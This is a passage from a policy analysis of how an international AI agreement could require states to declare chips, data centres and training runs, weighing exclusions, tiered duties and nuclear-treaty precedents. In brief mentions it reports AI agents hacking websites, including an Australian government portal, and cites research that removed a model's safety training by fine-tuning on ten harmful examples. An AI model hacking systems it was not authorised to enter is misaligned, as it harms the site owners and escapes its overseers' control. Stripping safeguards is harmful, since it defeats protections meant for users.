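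Negotiators would also have to decide what connects a chip to a state. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value, which the paper uses as a rough proxy for computing capacity. If an American company runs a data centre in Brazil for a German customer, the location, operator and user connect it to three different states. A link condition based on location would treat the data centre as Brazil's, while one based on the operator would put it in the American declaration.

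Officials could also compare two governments' reports on chips, as the IAEA does with nuclear exports. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes an example. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. This method works for hardware that crosses a border, but when a company in C rents chips that stay in A, no customs office records the rental. A's report would then have no counterpart unless C also had to report what its companies rent abroad.

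### What the exclusion could hide

Under the American design, 1.5 million of A's chips are missing from the declaration. How much this matters depends on what they could do.

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Together, they perform:

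1,500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6 × 10²⁰ operations per second

At this rate, they reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in about 4.6 hours. In 30 days, they can perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, about three times as many as the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which produced xAI's model Grok 4. B's 600,000 defence chips would need 11.6 hours to reach 10²⁵ operations.

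The assumed chip speed is probably too low for new hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. If A's defence chips were that fast, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in under two hours.

The 40% is harder to justify at this scale. This figure is the model FLOPs utilisation, which is the arithmetic that training needs each second divided by the chips' theoretical maximum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% and reports that Google reached 46% when it trained its PaLM model on 6,144 chips. A's defence fleet is more than 200 times as large.

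Larger groups of chips tend to be less efficient, because the chips must keep exchanging results during training and some wait while others catch up. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on language models for Portuguese, utilisation fell from 53% on 16 chips to 46% on 256. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a much larger model trained on up to 4,096 chips. At that size, the system achieved about 80% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would have given, and only after engineers had reworked the model, the communication software and the network settings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the new communication software that Meta had to build for groups of more than 100,000 chips.

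A's chips would probably also be in several places. In mid-2026, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, so 1.5 million chips would have filled more than two sites of that size. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken New Carlisle. Connections between distant sites are slower than those inside a building, which would reduce utilisation further unless the developers used training methods that exchange less data.

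The next table shows how much these problems could change the result. It includes groups of 100,000 and 5,000 chips because A may not be able to make its whole defence fleet work together.

| Chips working together | Share of rated speed | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | 40% | 4.6 hours | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,500,000 | 20% | 9.3 hours | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
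| 1,500,000 | 4% | 46 hours | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 40% | 2.9 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 5,000 | 40% | 58 days | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |

Even if poor networking wasted nine-tenths of their computing power, A's defence chips would reach 10²⁵ operations within two days. A could also avoid most of the problem by using a fifteenth of the chips, all on one site. The bottom row matters because Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that developers could combine many such clusters in one training run. Under the exclusion, A would not need to hide these clusters because it could lawfully leave them out of its declaration.

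The more doubtful assumption is that the armed forces would stop all their other work and give every chip to one training run for a month. They probably wouldn't, but diverting 100,000 chips would take less than 7% of the fleet.

These chips also have uses besides training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for all its work, including research, training and serving around a billion users. In this invented world, the exclusion could conceal an AI developer using almost as much compute as OpenAI did then.

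### How closely the example matches real compute

The best current estimates come from customs records. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world. A Taiwanese news report on the same research (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*) adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

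The results depend on what researchers measure. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on slower chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted chips and projected 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, which is close to the ratio between A and B. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead measures computing power by owner, wherever it is located, and attributes just over 5% to Chinese companies and more than 70% to five American companies.

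| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (A, B and C), number of chips | 76% | 23% | 1.5% |
| Computing power acquired since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Computing power, by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | not separated |

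The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the number for known Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. The ownership estimate also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts these at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. A declaration would be most useful where outside estimates vary this much.

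A therefore resembles the United States closely. B has more than twice China's computing power, though the difference in number of chips is smaller. C is a plausible size for a single country but much too small to represent all the others. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle. It found no major AI site operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The example's total size is realistic, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

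More realistic national shares change the percentages but not the ranking of the designs. Suppose A has 72% of the compute, B has 10% and the other parties have 18%, and A and B use the same proportions of their chips for defence and for other states as before. The American exclusion leaves 87% declared, up from 84%. The link condition covers 33%, up from 19%, because the other parties declare everything. Under the Russian and Chinese design, inspectors could visit 18% of the world's compute, up from 1.5%.

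The example's weakest assumption is that 15% of A's chips and 20% of B's are in defence use. These proportions are probably too high for today's United States and China, since most of the world's AI compute belongs to commercial companies that use it for their own products or rent it to customers. But the argument about the exclusion also holds for a smaller defence fleet. If only 1% of A's chips did defence work, that would still be 100,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in three days.

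The count also assumes that all chips are equally fast. A real agreement would do better to measure computing power in H100-equivalents, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. Otherwise a state could replace its chips with fewer, faster ones and report a decline. But H100-equivalents are only approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them from the manufacturers' specifications for 8-bit arithmetic and warns that actual performance can differ.

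### Matching the scope to the purpose

The percentages so far are each declaration's share of all the compute in the invented world. A better test is its share of the compute that matters for the agreement's purpose.

| Purpose of the agreement | Relevant accelerators | Declared under the American exclusion | Declared under the British link condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop dangerous AI from spreading to other states | 2,500,000 in C or serving states like it | 2,500,000 (100%) | 2,500,000 (100%) |
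| Put similar burdens on competing companies | 11,100,000 in civil use | 11,100,000 (100%) | 2,500,000 (23%) |
| Limit development by A and B | 13,000,000 in A and B | 10,900,000 (84%) | 2,300,000 (18%) |

If the only aim is to stop other states from acquiring dangerous AI, the link condition covers all the relevant chips. Adding A's and B's domestic data centres would cost money and expose secrets without revealing anything about the states the agreement restricts. The British and French nuclear protocols follow the same reasoning. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which groups 28 possible verification methods by target, also lists measures against the spread of AI separately from checks on declared chips and the search for secret projects.

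The nuclear analogy is weaker for AI models than for chips. A company in A could train a model for domestic customers on chips that serve nobody abroad, then publish the weights for anyone to download. The link condition would never cover the chips, yet any state with enough hardware could run the model. An agreement against the spread of AI would therefore need a separate duty to report models before their developers publish them or transfer them abroad, whoever the original customers were.

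In an agreement that limits what A and B develop, the link condition would leave out 10.7 million of their 13 million chips. C would learn about the computing services it already buys but almost nothing about the race between A and B. The Russian and Chinese design would be worse, because inspectors could not check even the chips that A and B declared.

The American exclusion looks much better for this purpose, with 84% of the leaders' chips declared, but a state that wanted to break the limit would use the other 16%. According to Baker and colleagues, a verification system is generally about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is, because a rational cheater chooses the place where detection is least likely. They allow for exceptions, such as when cheating in that place takes far more resources than elsewhere. Here, A would need very few extra resources, because the chips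 are already there and the agreement allows A to leave them undeclared.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors cannot find hidden data centres, the system monitors only the compute that governments choose to show. An exclusion written into the agreement would create the same problem, even if inspectors became very good at finding secret sites.

A stricter tier for states above a million accelerators would direct most of the inspectors' attention to A and B, which suits an agreement that limits the leaders. But on the same assumptions as before, C's 200,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 35 hours, so an agreement with that limit would have to monitor C closely as well. C would need about 145 days of continuous training to reach a limit of 10²⁷, and inspectors could reasonably visit less often.

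## Whether an AI agreement may ask less or more of leading AI powers

An AI agreement could lawfully require more or less of the leading AI powers than of other parties. International law rests on the consent of states, as Pearls and Irritations' *The legal logic behind Israel and Iran’s nuclear divide* explains, so a government may choose to give up a weapon that others keep. It may likewise agree to declare chips that others do not.

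International law sets few limits on how unequal an agreement's terms can be. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state joined because another unlawfully threatened or used force, and no treaty binds a state that has not accepted it. An agreement in which Brazil declared every data centre and the United States declared none, or the reverse, would be valid if both governments ratified it freely.

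Consent is harder to interpret when the rules change after a state has joined. A 2011 article for the verification research group VERTIC, republished by NTI, accepted that all treaties are formally voluntary but argued that non-nuclear-weapon states should not treat the Additional Protocol as optional. On this view, they had already accepted the IAEA's safeguards system by joining the NPT, and that system was always going to develop. The 2010 Review Conference, however, had said that concluding a protocol was each state's sovereign decision. An AI agreement would face this problem sooner, because its thresholds would need frequent changes. A state that lets officials tighten a limit has accepted the procedure, but it may not feel morally bound by every duty that results.

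### Five tests of an unequal duty

Legitimacy is a harder standard to meet than legality. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, defines it as a general belief that a rule is valid and proper and so ought to be obeyed. She argues that rules need not demand the same of every state if the inequality has a principled basis, but that legitimacy breaks down if the only basis is the self-interest of a powerful few.

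This definition concerns what states believe, and they can be wrong about what is fair. But a treaty depends on their cooperation, so it needs reasons that they could accept from one another. Five tests help to find such reasons:

- Consent: did each party accept the terms, and could it realistically have refused them?
- Fit with purpose: does the difference between parties follow from what the agreement is meant to achieve?
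- Something in return: do the parties that do more, or give up more, get something for it?
- Capacity: is each party's burden in proportion to what it can carry?
- Change: can a party move from one class to another as the facts change, and could the inequality end?

Consent is the easiest test to meet formally and the least informative, because a state might accept terms it considers unfair if refusing would leave it worse off. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, for example, a state that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips. The most important test is whether a duty serves the agreement's purpose, since a duty that does not wastes everyone's effort, however fairly the parties share it.

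### The nuclear bargain and its critics

The NPT offered the non-nuclear-weapon states two main things in return for giving up nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states promised in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology. Tannenwald considers this bargain the principled basis for the treaty's inequality. In her account, other states tolerated the inequality during the Cold War and became impatient after it ended.

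The parties made the treaty permanent in 1995. Arab states accepted this without a vote only because the conference also called on all states in the Middle East to join, a demand aimed at Israel. The conference declared for the first time that the treaty's goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons, not only to negotiate about them. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states accepted thirteen steps towards disarmament, but at the next review conference, in 2005, the United States and other nuclear-weapon states refused to acknowledge them. By then, the other parties could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

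Tannenwald lists several complaints that follow from this history. Inspectors look for violations by non-nuclear-weapon states, but no institution monitors disarmament by the five. Safeguards are compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states but voluntary for the five. Some suppliers want states without uranium enrichment plants to promise never to build them, although many rich countries already have them. An Egyptian ambassador complained that Middle Eastern states felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". A Brazilian delegate argued that reviews of the treaty should reduce its basic asymmetry rather than add to it.

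The dispute over enrichment has a close parallel in AI. If an agreement capped new training runs after the leading AI powers had built their most capable models, those powers could keep models that nobody else was allowed to build, even though the same cap would apply to everyone.

Hamidi argues that the treaty's 1967 cut-off date ties the definition of a nuclear-weapon state to the material facts of one historical moment, so the definition does not help to distinguish nuclear-weapon states from other states in more general terms. Disputes over this division gave rise to the phrase "nuclear apartheid".

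India used the treaty's discrimination as a reason to stay out and build its own weapons. It said it would join only if the nuclear-weapon states firmly committed to eliminating their arsenals by a set date. In 2005, President Bush agreed to nuclear trade with India if it separated its civil and military facilities and put the civil ones under safeguards. Indian leaders thought the deal corrected an old injustice. Many non-nuclear-weapon states took it as a sign that the West objected less to nuclear weapons than to certain countries having them. Pakistan asked for the same exception and did not get it, then blocked talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material.

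Defenders of the NPT answer that an unfair treaty is a good one if it prevents catastrophe, as they believe the NPT has. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes Christopher Ford, a lawyer and former American non-proliferation official, who argues that stability matters far more than unequal distribution. In March 1963, President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states, but today there are nine. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but so are American security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme, and many governments' judgement that they were safer without one.

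Ford's argument works only if the danger comes mainly from more states having the weapon. Some dangers of AI also come mainly from its spread, such as models that help people build biological weapons. Others could come from a single developer that loses control of its own system. For those, limiting the number of states with advanced AI would not be enough, and an agreement that left the existing leaders unexamined would miss the most likely source of harm.

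Some conservative critics of arms control also doubt that unfairness affects what states do. They argue that governments seek nuclear weapons for security and use fairness as an excuse. Tannenwald replies that many complaints about unfairness come from states that are not seeking weapons. She believes unfairness makes those states reluctant to accept stronger safeguards and other new duties, though she acknowledges that security and economic interests matter too.

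The record of the Additional Protocol supports a modest version of her claim. Most non-nuclear-weapon states accepted the full text despite the lighter terms for the five nuclear-weapon states, and states that refused it gave several other reasons. Unfairness seems to make a treaty harder to strengthen, but it has not destroyed this one. Pretorius and Sauer go further and ask when states could legitimately abandon the NPT, since it has not brought about disarmament in fifty years. They describe the question as taboo among arms control specialists.

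An unfair rule does not automatically entitle everyone to what the privileged states have. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass examines arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons, including the argument from consistency, and finds most of them badly flawed, along with the arguments for keeping many of the established arsenals. Likewise, if the leading AI powers may train dangerous models and others may not, the others have a good complaint, but the better remedy may be to restrict the leading powers too.

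### The case for asking less

The main practical argument for lighter duties is that the leading AI powers might otherwise stay out. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, so an agreement without them would cover little of it. The five nuclear-weapon states were in a similar position in 1997, and other governments preferred limited protocols to none.

The strength of this argument depends on the agreement's purpose. As in the invented example, light declarations could be enough to stop dangerous AI from spreading to other states, but not to limit the leading AI powers.

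Governments may also accept heavier duties than they first say they will. The United States and China have both accepted many inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also binds their rivals. Each leading AI power may care more about whether the other has the same duty than about how heavy it is. Negotiators could test this by proposing full declarations from both before offering either an exemption.

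Another argument is that declarations could reveal dangerous secrets. A complete register of data centres would show an enemy which buildings to bomb or hack and how many chips each contains. Reports that included training code could help thieves copy the most capable models, just as careless nuclear declarations could help someone build a bomb. That would defeat the purpose of an agreement against the spread of dangerous AI.

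These dangers are real, but they are mainly reasons to control who sees a declaration and how detailed it is. A state can report its chips and the size of its training runs without handing over code, and the inspecting body can restrict who sees the locations. Satellites can already find most very large data centres if nobody hides them, so registering those would reveal less than it might seem. Information about cooling, power supplies and security is more sensitive, but inspectors don't need all of it to count chips.

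Secrecy also doesn't justify special treatment for the leading AI powers alone. France and India have military secrets too, and a small country's only AI company could be ruined if a foreign competitor stole its methods. If an agreement needs a national security exclusion, every party should be able to use it on the same conditions. One condition could be a yearly report of how many chips the state has withheld. Inspectors could not visit those chips, but they could compare the reported number with sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips.

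Finally, supporters of lighter duties can argue that a partial declaration is better than none. Russia's export reports are useful to the IAEA even though inspectors cannot visit the factories. Under a first AI agreement, states might at first declare only the number of civil data centres, then add detail as governments came to trust the procedure.

A partial declaration does harm if other governments mistake it for a complete one. A country that believed it had seen most of a rival's compute might cut back on its own intelligence work or relax its defences. A temporary concession can also become permanent, as many non-nuclear-weapon states think has happened under the NPT. Requiring the declaring state to describe what it had left out, as countries do when they use the flexibility in the Paris Agreement, would reduce the first risk. The second would be reduced if the exemption expired on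 a fixed date unless the other parties voted to renew it, so that the exempt state could not prolong it by blocking a decision.

### The case for asking more

Heavier duties for the leading AI powers would put the work where most of the risk and capacity are. The first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI found that computing power for AI is heavily concentrated in the United States and China, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Many countries have very little to declare. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 39 countries hosted any public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing), and only 30 of them offered the graphics processors commonly used for AI.

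Other countries also need assurance about the leading AI powers, because the effects of those powers' models cross borders. In 2026, AI agents from the American company OpenAI hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Australia could not have learned about that danger by declaring its own data centres. The United States and China can use their large intelligence services to watch each other, but most governments have no comparable way to check either.

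Tannenwald similarly argues that the burden of compliance must fall much more heavily on the nuclear-weapon states than it has in the past. She also quotes the political scientist Cecilia Albin, who holds that arms control agreements last only when they balance the essential concerns of all parties. For a country with few chips, the essential concern may be what happens in the data centres of the leading AI powers.

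The leading AI powers can refuse an agreement that asks more of them. A majority of states could write a treaty with heavy duties for the United States, but they could not make it ratify. The Kyoto Protocol suggests that the Senate dislikes commitments that apply only to listed countries. To get the leading powers' consent, the other parties would have to offer something in return, such as help in tracking smuggled chips or a binding promise that they will not build the most dangerous systems themselves. Inspections of each leading power's main rival would probably be more attractive.

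Heavy duties may also push work to places with less oversight. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that this happens when authorities restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative. He cites the US Justice Department's breakup of a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

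This is only indirect evidence about declarations, since the smugglers and employees were evading bans. A duty to report is usually easier to obey than a ban, so fewer people should try as hard to avoid it. But a strict tier for states with more than a million chips would give companies a new reason to move. An American company could spread its next data centres across several countries, keeping each country's total below the threshold. The agreement could prevent this by also counting the chips that each company owns or controls worldwide.

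Duties based on large holdings can miss dangers that need very little computation. Gomes cites work by Qi and colleagues (2024), who removed a model's safety training by training it further on as few as ten harmful examples, for under $0.20. Anyone who downloads a capable model might do something similar. Declarations of large data centres would not reveal this, whichever states had to make them. This is another reason for a separate duty to report models before their developers publish them.

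A fixed list of leading AI powers would also go out of date, as the climate convention's Annex I has. It would do so faster, because a single construction programme can change a country's position in AI within a few years.

### One rule, with duties that rise with holdings

A tiered duty could avoid naming any country. Every state would register clusters above a low threshold. A state with a larger total would also report its major training runs, and one above a still higher threshold would accept continuous monitoring. At first the top tier might contain only the United States and China, but the same text would apply to India or the United Arab Emirates if either built enough data centres. A state could leave the tier by reducing its holdings, as states that possess chemical weapons can.

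| Test | Less from the leading powers | More from a named list | One rule that rises with holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Easiest for the leading powers to accept | Hardest for them to accept | Depends on the thresholds |
| Fit with purpose | Good against the spread of AI, poor for limiting the leading powers | Good for limiting the leading powers while the list is current | Good for both, if the lowest threshold is low enough |
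| Something in return | Other parties need a promise they can enforce | The leading powers need checks on each other and restraint by others | Every party can see comparable reports |
| Capacity | Poor | Good at first | Good, with help for poorer states |
| Change | Poor if a fixed list decides who is exempt | Poor | Good if the parties update the thresholds |

The tiered rule does best on these tests, but governments could still manipulate it. In the invented example, State A has ten million chips and State B has three million. B would want the top tier to start at four million, so that only A is in it. A would want a threshold below three million. Either number would look neutral in the text. The parties should therefore have to justify a threshold by what a stock of that size could do, such as complete a prohibited training run within a month, and not just by saying that the stock is large.

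Thresholds would also need regular revision because training methods improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, about 37,000 chips could within three years train a model that now needs a million. A fixed threshold would leave increasingly capable projects in the lower tiers. Automatic annual reviews would help, provided no single state could block the result.

A low threshold, by contrast, would burden countries that have few officials to prepare reports, because it would cover their universities and small companies. The rule could give these countries more time, shorter forms and paid help without exempting them. Help with paperwork costs far less than the compute, and a state with only three registered clusters should not need a large agency to describe them.

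Equal treatment also has to extend beyond the declarations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China special powers that would undermine an otherwise equal rule. A fairer version would send comparable summaries to every party and would not let a state vote on an inspection of its own territory. The inspecting body could keep the most sensitive details confidential.

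Even this version treats states unequally in practice, since nearly all the monitoring would take place in two countries. That inequality is easier to defend than the nuclear one because a leading AI power could see exactly which of its holdings caused the extra duty, and any other state that built as much would have the same duty.

### What governments have said

The American government opposes binding international rules on AI in general. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, in June 2026, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and to form partnerships among market economies. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to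 control AI. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

American domestic AI policy is also largely voluntary. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing, and officials use a classified process to choose which models it covers.

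The United States has been more willing to make limited commitments with China, such as September's channel for AI incidents and November's agreement on human involvement in major military decisions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said competition with China would not affect the agreement on military decisions, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In mid-November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

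China has publicly been more favourable to international rules. In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office called for the UN to play a pivotal role in governing AI and other new technologies, with every country taking part and developing countries having more say. It rejected "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by groups of countries, and asked major countries in particular to be prudent in their military use of AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. At the Shenzhen talks in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

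China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues describe it as part of an alternative structure for governing AI, while Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation.

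Developing countries have asked for rules and resources. At the General Assembly in September, President Lula of Brazil called for regulation of AI and large technology companies and warned against technology without rules or transparency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, saying that the leading countries must share information about emerging safety risks.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, brought together all 193 member states. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking fits developing countries' long-standing demand for access to technology, though it covers governments of all kinds and is not a joint position of developing countries.

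### What these positions suggest about declarations

None of these statements accepts or rejects a duty to declare chips, data centres or training runs to other governments, so any conclusion about declarations is an inference. Guterres came closest to addressing such a duty, but he asked for information about risks, which a country could share without revealing how much compute it has.

The American statements suggest that the United States would refuse a multilateral declaration at present. Lighter terms might not change its answer, because Trump objects to international control itself rather than to a particular burden. For now, this weakens the practical case for asking less. A confidential exchange with China seems more plausible, since the United States has already accepted bilateral commitments. Even that would be difficult if it covered military computing. A presidential memorandum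 of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so the United States is unlikely to welcome such limits from other countries.

China's position is harder to interpret. Its opposition to discriminatory rules is more consistent with equal or tiered duties than with a privileged class for the leading AI powers. But China benefits from privileged status under the NPT and has not given it up. China also maintains in the white paper that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions, which suggests that it might resist detailed reports on its AI compute. However, it has accepted chemical inspections, which suggests that it might agree to such reports.

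On nuclear disarmament, China argues that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should make deep cuts first. It could make the same argument about AI, where the United States has several times as much compute as China. China might then support a tiered duty in principle and try to set the top threshold above its own holdings.

China's support for UN oversight may also depend on trade. Just Security interprets Beijing's promotion of global technological cooperation as a response to American export controls. If that is right, China might want access to better chips in return for detailed declarations, but the United States treats its lead in chips as a matter of security. The two governments could therefore agree on what to report but not on what China should receive in return.

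Developing countries would probably support heavier reporting by the leading AI powers, but they have less reason to welcome reporting duties of their own. Governments gave priority to capacity-building, which suggests that offers such as access to computing power, training for officials and a real vote on the rules might persuade these countries to accept such duties. The NPT included a similar offer of peaceful technology, and many members think they received too little. An AI agreement could avoid that dispute by stating how much computing time or money each contributor owes and when, and by requiring contributors to declare what they have delivered.
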